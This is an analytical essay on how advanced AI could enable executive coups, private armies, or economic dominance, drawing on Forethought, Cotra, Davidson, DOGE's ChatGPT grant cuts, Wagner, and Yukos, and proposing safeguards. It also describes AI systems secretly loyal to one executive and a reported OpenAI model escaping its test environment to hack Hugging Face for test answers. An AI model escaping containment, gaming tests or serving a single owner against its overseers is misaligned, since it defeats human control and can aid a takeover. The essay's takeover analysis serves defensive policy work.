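Forethought describes how this could happen in a democracy. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and only minimally check whether orders are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. The systems could then help him with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and targeting opponents, and he might eventually carry out an executive coup.

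The president in this scenario can present the change as a way to save money or improve services, and may believe it himself. That makes it hard to tell when ordinary reform becomes a takeover.

Automation could also let governments use the many legal powers they rarely exercise because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can legally audit any of a country's 400,000 businesses but has enough staff for only 2,000 audits a year, an average of one per business every 200 years. If AI systems raised the number to 100,000, the average would be one every four years, and the office could also audit every newspaper and opposition donor annually. Parliament would not have to pass a new law, and no inspector would be in a position to notice the pattern and object.

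The same increase could serve the public by catching tax evaders who now escape. Whether a government can use it against political opponents depends on who selects the cases and whether anyone outside the government can examine the selection. Until now, a shortage of inspectors has limited government power by accident, so most countries have not had to write rules that do the same.

Forethought also expects AI to provide better strategy, more effective propaganda and ways around constitutional safeguards. A leader in Orbán's position needed skilled lawyers to work out which rules a two-thirds majority could change and in what order. An AI system might do that work in a day, and might find legal options for a leader with a smaller majority. But a legal argument helps only if judges accept it or can't enforce their rejection of it, and propaganda has to compete with what the other side produces.

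These advantages would be much smaller if opposition parties, courts and journalists had equally capable systems. They could then search a 500-page bill for hidden changes as quickly as the government drafted it. Forethought therefore recommends that AI developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, that legislatures build their own technical expertise, and that governments ban the use of official AI systems for partisan ends. A ruling party with a large majority could repeal this ban, so the ban would offer most protection where the party expects to lose power one day and face the same systems in its rivals' hands.

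### The Department of Government Efficiency

Orbán changed Hungary's laws and then used them, whereas the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in the United States began by gaining access to the government's computers. President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an executive order that renamed an existing technology unit. Elon Musk, who led it at first, had given $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections, according to Birhane and colleagues.

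The team was small, and IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* (2026) reports that six of its engineers were between 19 and 24 years old and had no meaningful experience of government. The team sought access to the Treasury systems that pay the government's bills, the personnel office's records of federal workers, and the Social Security Administration's files on the public. If Weber was right that officials draw power from what they alone know, access to these databases could give a few outsiders some of that power without years of training.

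Courts limited this access but did not end it:

- **Treasury payments.** A judge restricted DOGE's access in early 2025 and later eased the restrictions. In September 2026 a court dismissed the case because the programme had ended and there was too little evidence that DOGE had withheld payments, as Moore (2026), in *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*, reports for the conservative outlet RedState. Two former DOGE members still had posts at the Treasury.
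- **Personnel records.** In June 2025 a federal judge in New York found that the personnel office had probably broken privacy law by opening its systems to DOGE, and limited further access.
- **Social Security files.** A judge barred DOGE from most of the data in March 2025 and ordered it to delete what it had taken. On 6 June the Supreme Court let DOGE resume access while the case continued, by six votes to three.

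Some of Trump's own appointees also resisted Musk. When he had the personnel office email federal workers in February 2025 to ask what they had done that week, the heads of several agencies, including the FBI, told their staff not to reply. The agency heads were protecting their authority over their departments.

The best-documented use of AI was to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research and museums. Two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were looking for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI. Neither man had worked in the humanities or in grant administration, and they did not use the agency's expert reviewers.

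In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. DOGE put the signature of the granting agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, on the cancellation letters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. McDonald testified that he did not think one of the projects, an anthology of Jewish writing about the Holocaust, was wasteful or related to DEI. DOGE had overruled him, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

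This supports Weber more than Marx. Two outsiders could use the agency's letterhead and its chairman's signature, and the grants stopped even though the chairman disagreed with at least one decision. ChatGPT played a modest part, since an office of clerks could have sorted the same descriptions. But it let two people do the work without clerks, who might have objected or asked how DEI was defined.

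On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that Congress had given DOGE no authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). If other courts agree, officials will remain responsible for decisions they have AI make.

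The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. It required the government to withdraw its letters but did not order immediate payment. A theatre or research project that lost its funding in 2025 may have closed before it could benefit. Courts that take a year to decide are a weaker check when AI lets a small team make a thousand decisions in a few weeks.

DOGE's effect on the workforce is harder to judge. People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* (2026) cites a government figure that more than 260,000 employees left in 2025 under cost-cutting measures, which included early retirement and a hiring freeze as well as dismissals. DOGE claimed to have saved about $215 billion of Musk's original $2 trillion target, but independent reviewers could not fully verify the claim. Some agencies reinstated employees after finding that the cuts had damaged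 critical work. AI had not replaced these employees, so their return shows only that the government still needed them with the technology it was using.

By November 2025 the head of the personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central body. It officially expired on 4 July 2026, the date set in Trump's order, with more than a dozen lawsuits still pending and no final report planned. Defenders saw it as a necessary shock to a bloated bureaucracy, while critics pointed to judges' repeated findings that it had probably broken the law.

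Musk left the government in May 2025, when his 130 days as a temporary employee ran out. He was extremely rich and had placed his own recruits inside the agencies, but his authority over them came from the president. Some of those recruits moved into permanent government jobs, where they answered to the president's appointees.

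## Building an armed force outside the state

Musk's recruits could give orders in federal agencies only because the president backed them. Someone with his own army would not need that backing, and advanced AI might let a company manufacture one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, calls this "self-built hard power", by which he means creating armed forces and enough economic strength to overthrow the government.

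The argument is that a small group with AI far better at research than anyone else's could use it to design new weapons. Robots would build the weapons in factories that employ hardly anyone, so few people could report it. The weapons would then disable the government before its own forces could respond. Of the ways Forethought describes to stage a coup with military AI, only this one could work if the state's army had automated nothing.

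An executive whose company had a near monopoly on advanced AI might try to build an armed force outside the state. A head of state or senior officer might also try, by abusing military procurement to build a personal guard. Forethought mentions the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, as an example of procurement with less oversight than usual. Unlike the executive, an official who did this would still need the state, because he would be spending its money under its authority.

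### Why private armies have been slow and easy to notice

Forethought accepts that nobody today could build a private army able to challenge the national one. It would take many people a long time, and the government would notice the army and shut it down long before it was strong enough. Its owner would have to find recruits, train them somewhere, buy weapons from suppliers who need licences to sell them, and pay wages for months before any fighting. The East India Company could do all this openly because it had a royal charter, and the armed groups of eastern Congo could do so because the government had lost control there.

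Anyone recruited into a plot might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that nobody reports the plot for a year is then about 37% with 1,000 participants and 98% with 20. AI could help a plotter by reducing how many people he needs and how long he needs them.

### Designing the weapons

Forethought expects that AI from a single project could eventually do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop such systems could run hundreds of millions of copies of them. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million very capable people helping him plot.

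These claims rest on how fast AI is improving compared with human research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. It also estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms and improvements after training each multiply the effect by about three a year. Together, these gains have been equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30 times a year. If AI systems come to do research as well as people, and keep improving at anything like that rate, a century of technological progress might fit into a decade.

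Progress would be uneven, because AI can speed up thinking more than experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Weapons are probably in between. Software that steers a drone can improve in simulation, but somebody still has to build the drone and test it outdoors, where other people may see it.

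A plotter also needs better AI than rivals and governments have. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years, so their products are fairly interchangeable. But once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a few months could make an enormous difference. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's rate.

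Cotra argues that the police and the armed forces would then depend entirely on the leading company, because only its AI could protect them from attackers with advanced AI of their own. If its systems were loyal to the chief executive, the government would be as compromised as if it were staffed by foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company could refuse to sell its best AI to anyone. She thinks it plausible that it could then develop weapons quickly enough to pose a real threat to the American military. The company would not need the state's help to do this, but the state would have to leave it alone for long enough.

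AI companies have partly automated their research, though people still direct it. This makes the first part of Cotra's argument more credible than it was a few years ago, but it doesn't show that any company could pull far ahead of the others. Success at improving software also doesn't show that AI can manage the physical testing that new weapons need.

### Building them in quantity

A plotter who has weapon designs still needs a way to produce the weapons. In Forethought's drone scenario, the company converts factories it built for ordinary business. Forethought compares this to Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution gave it broad economic strength and technologies that it later used for conquest.

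Robots are still much too limited to serve as a private armed force, and that is a bigger obstacle than money. Forethought cites a rough estimate from early 2025 that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life. Mass production could bring that below $1. A company running 100,000 robots day and night would pay nearly $16 billion a year at the higher rate and less than $0.9 billion at the lower one. The largest technology companies could afford even the higher figure.

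The harder problem is getting robots that can do the work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most of these are fixed arms that repeat a few movements, and people have to set them up again for each new product. Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 were below 20,000. At that rate, a workforce of 100,000 would take more than five years of the whole world's output. Forethought acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

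Even a well-supported factory takes time to reach full production. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and did not reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944. The plant had more than 40,000 workers at its peak, and the American government paid for the aircraft. Small drones are much easier to make than bombers. Ukraine says it produced about two million in 2024, though this took many workers and a large supply of imported parts.

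A company that wanted only small drones might therefore not need a whole robot economy. It would still need enough automation to make the drones without workers who knew their purpose, and to operate them without thousands of human pilots. Looking further ahead, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, warns in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that one to three companies could take over most jobs, and that robot armies commanded by superintelligent AI would eventually hold the real hard power.

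### How long a plot could stay secret

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why speed matters so much. Let *h* be the monthly rate at which outsiders discover a plot and stop it, and suppose that it stays constant. Over a very short time *dt*, the plot survives with probability 1 − *h dt*. Multiplying these probabilities together over *T* months gives the chance that it lasts that long:

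exp(−*hT*)

| Monthly rate *h* | Chance of lasting 24 months | Chance of lasting 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 0.4 | under 0.1% | 9% |

If *h* is 0.1, a plot that takes two years has a 9% chance of lasting long enough, and one that takes six months has a 55% chance. AI that made the work four times faster would make the plot six times as likely to last long enough, even if the plotter hid it no better.

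Replacing people would help him as well. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible informers, leaks alone add about 0.08 to *h*. If the other risks added 0.02, automating all the participants would reduce *h* from 0.1 to 0.02, and the six-month plot would stay secret 89% of the time.

But AI could also help the people looking for him. It could compare electricity use, deliveries and satellite images across thousands of sites, which no government has the staff to do by hand. Survival depends only on *h* multiplied by *T*, so better detection that raised *h* from 0.1 to 0.4 would cancel the benefit of working four times faster. The six-month plot would again have a 9% chance of survival.

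Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help a plotter avoid detection. If the government's detection tools came from his own company, they might be secretly loyal to him or much weaker than the systems he kept for himself. The government would do better to rely on evidence that his AI can't easily alter, such as photographs of a building site or readings from an electricity meter owned by someone else.

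The AI workers could also give the plot away. Kokotajlo refers to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and used previously unknown software flaws to hack another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. If a plotter's systems did something similar without his instruction, they might attract investigators. Systems that developers had trained to obey the law might also refuse to help him or might report him.

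The assumption of a constant *h* is probably wrong, because a plot may look suspicious only near the end. Suppose a company spends 18 months building ordinary robot factories, when *h* is 0.01, and then two months converting them to weapons, when *h* is 0.3. The monthly rates add up to 0.78, so the chance of lasting all 20 months is exp(−0.78), or 46%. If *h* had been 0.3 throughout, the chance would have been less than 1%. The executive in Forethought's scenario benefits from this late rise in suspicion, since he builds most of what he needs in public and for legitimate reasons.

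Officials who discovered the factories might still not stop the company. They might find that it had broken no law, or they might be afraid to act against a firm that their own departments relied on.

### Chips, electricity and land

Governments can stop a company without sending police to arrest its executives. Its data centres and factories need chips, power, raw materials and land, all of which leave it exposed to at least one state. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that nobody is meaningfully regulating the AI race between companies, or the one between the United States and China, and that the only constraints are financial and physical. If he is right, physical limits currently provide much of the restraint that laws might, though they slow honest companies as much as dangerous ones.

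Some of these limits would take effect sooner than others. A ban on chip sales would stop a company from expanding, but the chips it had already installed would keep working. Cutting off the company's electricity would stop those chips almost at once, unless it generated its own. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, so private generation on that scale would need gas pipelines or a great deal of land, both of which are hard to hide. Advanced chips come from a few specialised factories, so a company that wanted to make its own would have to develop a chip industry before it could build its army.

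Someone building a private armed force who feared interference from their own government could move to a country with a weaker one, where theories of state formation suggest that a private ruler has the best chance of succeeding. But countries with weak governments rarely have reliable electricity, good ports or many technicians. A rich country might invite them in and protect them, but they would then depend on that state.

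A government also needs to use these powers in time. Cotra thinks its police and army might come to rely on one company's AI. If they did, cutting off that company would disable them too, and the executive could threaten to withdraw his company's services. A government that kept a second supplier, or could still do essential work without AI, would be freer to act against the company.

### Wagner's mutiny

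Russia's Wagner Group was a large mercenary company that turned against the state that supplied it. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a businessman who had grown rich from government catering contracts. In January 2023 American officials estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, including 40,000 convicts from Russian prisons. It could not have grown this large in secret, but it did not need to, because the government found it useful.

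Wagner had its own commanders but relied on Russia's defence ministry for ammunition. During the battle for Bakhmut in the winter and spring of 2023, Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, repeatedly accused the ministry of withholding shells from his men. President Putin later said that the state had fully funded Wagner, including 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) for fighters' pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023.

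In June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. That would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused. On 24 June his men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without a fight and sent an armoured column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft, but hardly any ground troops tried to block the road. Prigozhin said the column got within 200 kilometres of the capital. He turned it back the same day, after the president of Belarus arranged a deal. Wagner gave up its heavy weapons in July, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August.

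Wagner's mutiny offers evidence for both sides of the argument. A private force moved hundreds of kilometres through a nuclear-armed state in a day, largely because soldiers who might have fought it stayed out of the way. But Prigozhin had no plan to replace the shells and money that came from the government he was threatening. He said he wanted to save Wagner and remove the military's leaders, not overthrow Putin, so even in revolt he was seeking better terms from the state.

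A company that made its own weapons would avoid Prigozhin's shortage of shells, but it might still attack for the same reason he did. The ministry's deadline gave him a few weeks to use his army or lose it, much as the attempt to break up the company does in Forethought's scenario. A government dissolving a private force might be safer if it secured the force's weapons and cut off its supplies before announcing a date.

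### Enough force to disable a government

The plotter would not have to defeat a whole army. Forethought lists coups that succeeded with tiny forces: 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Other soldiers may stay out because they fear bloodshed or don't know what is happening.

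These examples apply less well to a company, because the men who took part were soldiers of the state and the rest of the army could treat the coup as a change of leadership. An attack by a company's drones would look more like an invasion, and troops who might tolerate a general taking power could fight an executive who tried. Other countries may also intervene, as France did when it sent troops to Gabon and restored the president to office within days.

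Davidson compares self-built hard power to earlier military technologies that let small groups defeat large ones, such as the longbows that helped a small English army win at Agincourt in 1415. But an English king had raised that army. The British Empire, another of Davidson's examples, depended on a state and on companies that the state had chartered. He accepts that it would be new for a group inside a country to develop such technology quickly and use it to overthrow its own government.

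The war in Ukraine also gives some reason for doubt. Russia and Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers, and neither has disabled the other's government. But their leaders expect attacks and have air defences and shelters. A domestic attacker could begin close to his targets, with weapons they had never seen. But he might kill or capture a president and still face a legal successor, commanders at distant bases and, in a few countries, submarines carrying nuclear weapons.

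After a successful first strike, the executive in Forethought's scenario would therefore still have to persuade the surviving forces to stand down. They would be most likely to do so if the order came from an office they already obeyed, which gives him a practical reason to claim the title of head of state. He fought the state instead of using it, but he was also fighting for control of its offices and remaining weapons.

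A company might use its weapons only to keep the government out of its factories and data centres. It would then control an armed enclave in a country it did not govern. The state would still oppose it, and would have time to look for a way to cut off its supplies or build matching weapons.

### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants governments to supervise research on weapons that could enable a coup, so that no private company can pursue it alone. It wants both the executive and the legislature to take part, to prevent a few officials from keeping the results for themselves. Companies and outside auditors would test how good AI systems are at military research, and supervision would increase as the systems improve.

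Forethought bases its proposal for factories on what they could make, not on what their owners intend. A plant that produces general-purpose robots or drones would need safeguards if someone could quickly and discreetly convert it to weapons production. Forethought also suggests fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI doesn't behave as its designers expect. It would apply similar protections to ordinary robots that an owner could turn into a fighting force.

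These rules could cover many harmless businesses. If robots become as common as Forethought expects, the rules might cover a large share of manufacturing, which would be costly to inspect. Regulators could set a threshold based on how many weapons a site could make and how quickly. A plotter might then spread production over many small sites that each fell below the threshold, so inspectors would have to add up the capacity of all the sites one owner controls.

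Sharing AI more widely would instead prevent anyone from having exclusive access. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, which would also let more governments interrupt a dangerous project.

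The problem with Cotra's rule on sales is that a model able to design weapons for its owner could also design them for customers. Forethought expects companies to keep such abilities from the public for safety reasons. It favors sharing general reasoning and planning abilities as widely as is safe. Where public release is too risky, it favors giving access to many people within the company, its auditors and the different branches of government. That would help defenders keep up without giving every buyer a model that can design weapons, but outsiders would have to trust that the people with access were independent of the executive.

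Governments could also try to keep several companies at the same level of capability. Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make sure its AI is safe, and that the balance would be hard to arrange precisely. If more companies have dangerous technology, more people might also be able to misuse it. If five companies each independently had a 2% chance of attempting to seize power in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be almost 10%. Wide access is safest if it helps defenders more than attackers, and nobody yet knows whether that will be true of AI-designed weapons.

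A determined executive might evade all these rules or have them repealed, but Forethought argues that many people who could seize power would consider it only if an easy opportunity came along. An executive who already owned factories that could be converted to make weapons, and had the world's best weapons designer, might be tempted when the government tried to break up his company. If inspectors had been visiting the factories for years and his rivals had comparable AI, he would have to start plotting long before he had an army to protect him.

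## Outgrowing or bypassing the state through wealth

An executive could bypass the state without an army if his company's AI and robots produced most of what a country consumed. A company or country could gain this kind of economic dominance by growing much faster than everyone else for long enough. Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it, if governments stopped needing the people they govern.

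### The arithmetic of outgrowing

Suppose an actor's output grows at a continuous rate *g* and everyone else's at a rate *h*. After *t* years, the actor's output has multiplied by exp(*gt*) and everyone else's by exp(*ht*). If *d* is the gap between the two rates, *g* − *h*, then the ratio of the actor's output to everyone else's has multiplied by:

exp(*d* × *t*)

An actor that produces 1% of total output starts with a ratio of 1 to 99. To produce half, it needs a ratio of 1 to 1, so the ratio must grow by a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so *d* × *t* must equal about 4.6. The table gives the years needed to reach half of all output from different starting points.

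| Starting share | Gap of 0.03 a year | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 230 | 69 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 153 | 46 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 37 | 11 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

With a gap of 0.3, the ratio rises by about 35% each year. With a gap of 1, it multiplies by 2.7 each year.

No company today produces even the starting share of 1% of world output. That output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a company would have to add over $1 trillion in value annually, excluding what it buys from suppliers. Even the total sales of the largest companies are lower than that.

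Small companies often grow very fast, but nobody has seen a large part of the world economy do so. Open Philanthropy's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* examines whether AI could make world output grow by 30% a year. It describes such growth as wholly unprecedented and concludes that reaching it by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

### Why the gap might widen or close

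The table assumes that the gap in growth rates stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why it might widen. At present a rich country can't quickly turn its income into more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, it could build them, and they would produce the income to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

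Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and, under this equation, the larger one's output would become infinite after 20 years. The larger economy would be three times the size of the smaller after 10 years and eleven times after 18. No real economy can become infinite, so the equation could hold only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slowed growth. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

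**Trade** weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. It thinks the United States might reach that point through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is impossible, so the comparison presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

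A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leading country would still have the largest economy, and if its output was doubling every year, it would soon recover the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

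**Imitation** worries Forethought more. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training methods, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are also outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services to foreign manufacturers, who would build the new robots in their own countries.

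The effect can be large. If the gap starts at 1 and shrinks at a continuous rate *m* as others catch up, its total over all future years is 1/*m*. That total must exceed 4.6 for an actor starting with 1% of output to reach half. If the gap halves every 2.3 years, *m* is 0.3 and the total is 3.3, so the actor's share levels off at about 22%.

How fast other countries could copy the leader's products depends on how good their own AI is. In comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* argues that human engineers take months to work out how a new product was made, and that if the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replies that the engineers would have powerful AI too, perhaps bought from the leader. They agree that a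 six-month lead could be worth a great deal, but disagree about whether other countries would catch up in time.

**Taxation** would slow a company that grew by reinvesting its profits. Suppose the company could grow at a rate of 0.33 a year with no tax, while everyone else grew at 0.03. A 50% tax on its profits would cut its growth rate to 0.165 and narrow the gap from 0.30 to 0.135. The company would then take 34 years instead of 15 to go from 1% to half of all output, even if the government wasted the money. Moving production abroad would not necessarily let the company avoid tax. Davidson points out that if American companies built robots in Germany, the German government could tax the output.

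### Whether a country or a company could do it

Forethought tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. That would require a state, because American companies would want to sell to foreigners and the government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer. Forethought thinks an American-led alliance might outgrow authoritarian rivals this way by extending existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had already taken over the American state in a coup might use it to outgrow every other country, with obedient AI systems controlling what companies sold.

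Official American policy only partly fits this strategy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. But it says the administration aims for global dominance through technology exports. Exports might make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries technology to copy.

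Davidson thinks that a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get this by automating its research before its rivals, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging competitors. Meanwhile, it would fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government rely on its services.

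The company would then control nearly all the world's most capable mental labour, but somebody else would own the factories and machines. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Buying it would be impossible, so the company would need machines that could quickly build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, they would have to double every month:

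$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson later decided that the company's odds were better than this suggests, because its AI might improve far beyond human level before the nine months began. In the LessWrong discussion, he describes a plausible case with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in a month. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, so it would succeed only if the doubling kept getting faster. Davidson would still bet against the company succeeding.

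A company also has an advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. But it would depend on suppliers who knew how valuable they were. Davidson thinks ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits by threatening to wait six months and deal with a rival instead. The *AI 2027* author replies that an AI company might buy ASML, hire away its employees or pay ASML's suppliers to work directly for the AI company. All of these options need somebody to enforce contracts and transfers of ownership.

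Even enormous economic superiority might not bring control. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects in the same discussion that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepts that his essay should have addressed this, but says that such rapid growth would probably bring technology that could destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate. If so, wealth would bring control through military force, and the route would no longer be purely economic.

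An actor might also use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody yet controls, such as most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the earth. Forethought suggests that a country with 90% of world output could make its lead permanent by taking a similar share of the solar system's energy before others caught up. It is uncertain whether the country could take more than its existing share, since others would have strong reason to resist.

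### Property depends on enforcement

The main objection to the economic route is that wealth consists largely of legal claims. A billionaire's shares are entries in a register, and they give him control of a factory because managers, banks and courts respect the register. A state can change the entries or stop enforcing them. Cases in Russia and China show how quickly a state can do this.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos in 1995, when the Russian government was handing over large state companies cheaply in return for loans. The bank paid a little over $300 million for most of the shares. By 2003 Yukos was producing about a fifth of Russia's oil, and Khodorkovsky was the country's richest man. He funded opposition parties and, at a televised meeting, confronted President Putin about corruption.

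In October 2003, armed officers arrested Khodorkovsky aboard his plane at a Siberian airport. The tax authorities then demanded back taxes from his company, Yukos, that eventually exceeded $27 billion. They froze the company's assets, which made the taxes much harder to pay, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its largest production unit. An almost unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in 2013.

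Foreign courts could not save Yukos because their rulings had an effect only where somebody could enforce them. The company filed for bankruptcy in Texas just before the auction, and a judge there ordered the sale to stop. Western banks complied and suspended a loan to the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom, but the auction went ahead. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has not paid.

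China's government used gentler methods against Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. He also controlled Ant Group, whose payment app Alipay had about a billion users. In October 2020 he gave a speech criticising financial regulators and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares at a price that valued it at over $300 billion. Ten days after the speech, and two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

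Regulators then made Ant reorganise as a financial company under closer supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023 and kept about 6% of the votes. That July, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion. Ma never went to prison and remained very rich, but the government had taken away his control of a company that a large part of the population used every day.

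Both governments were authoritarian and faced little constraint from independent judges. A democracy would probably act more slowly and might lose in court. The two cases also don't show how often governments win, because when officials decide not to challenge a powerful company, there is no public confrontation to report. Still, they show that being the richest man in a country, or running a service that most of its people use, is not enough to protect an owner from a determined state.

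### Holding assets without a state's help

Some assets would survive a hostile government better than others.

| Asset | What the owner relies on | What he has left if his government cancels his rights |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and bank deposits | Registers, banks and courts | Only what he holds in other countries |
| Patents and licences | Courts that stop others from copying | The knowledge, which rivals can now use |
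| Factories, mines and data centres | Police, power and deliveries | The site, until somebody removes him |
| Cryptocurrency | People willing to accept it | The coins, if he alone has the keys |
| Trained AI models | Secrecy, and computers to run them on | Copies, if he can use computers elsewhere |

An owner could protect his sites with a private army or look for another state to shelter him. He might need neither if his own government could not do without what his company supplied. Khodorkovsky did not have this protection, because Yukos's wells and workers could produce the same oil for Rosneft. An AI company might be different if its systems were loyal only to its owner. Soldiers could occupy the data centre and find that the AI refused to work for them. The government would then have to retrain the models, buy a rival's, or go without. The owner would need little enforcement from the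 state, at least until it found a substitute.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how companies might become this important. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies their own, more permissive laws. This helps the companies buy other businesses, including energy and logistics firms, until they have absorbed much of the economy in what he calls an "AI black hole". They could then put pressure on a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as workers do by withdrawing their labour in a general strike.

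Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk, not a forecast, and says it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. In his scenario, the companies become powerful enough to threaten governments, but they need at least one government's help to do so. The state starts by writing the special laws and later, for security reasons, brings the companies into partnership with its defence and intelligence agencies.

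### Subduing or ignoring a government

A company could escape a state's control without replacing the state. Susana Coroado takes this view in *Leviathan vs Goliath* (2023), a working paper from re:constitution, a European programme on democracy and the rule of law. She does not expect large technology companies to replace states, because companies with economic power do not necessarily seek political power, and economic power may not be able to substitute for it. But she warns that such wealth may let companies "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power" (quoted in Singh and Reuel, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, 2025).

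A company can deter a government from acting, without capturing it, by making officials fear the consequences. If it provides many jobs and much tax revenue, it can discourage regulation just by mentioning that it might leave. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where they say the technology industry contributed 17.7% of national output in 2024.

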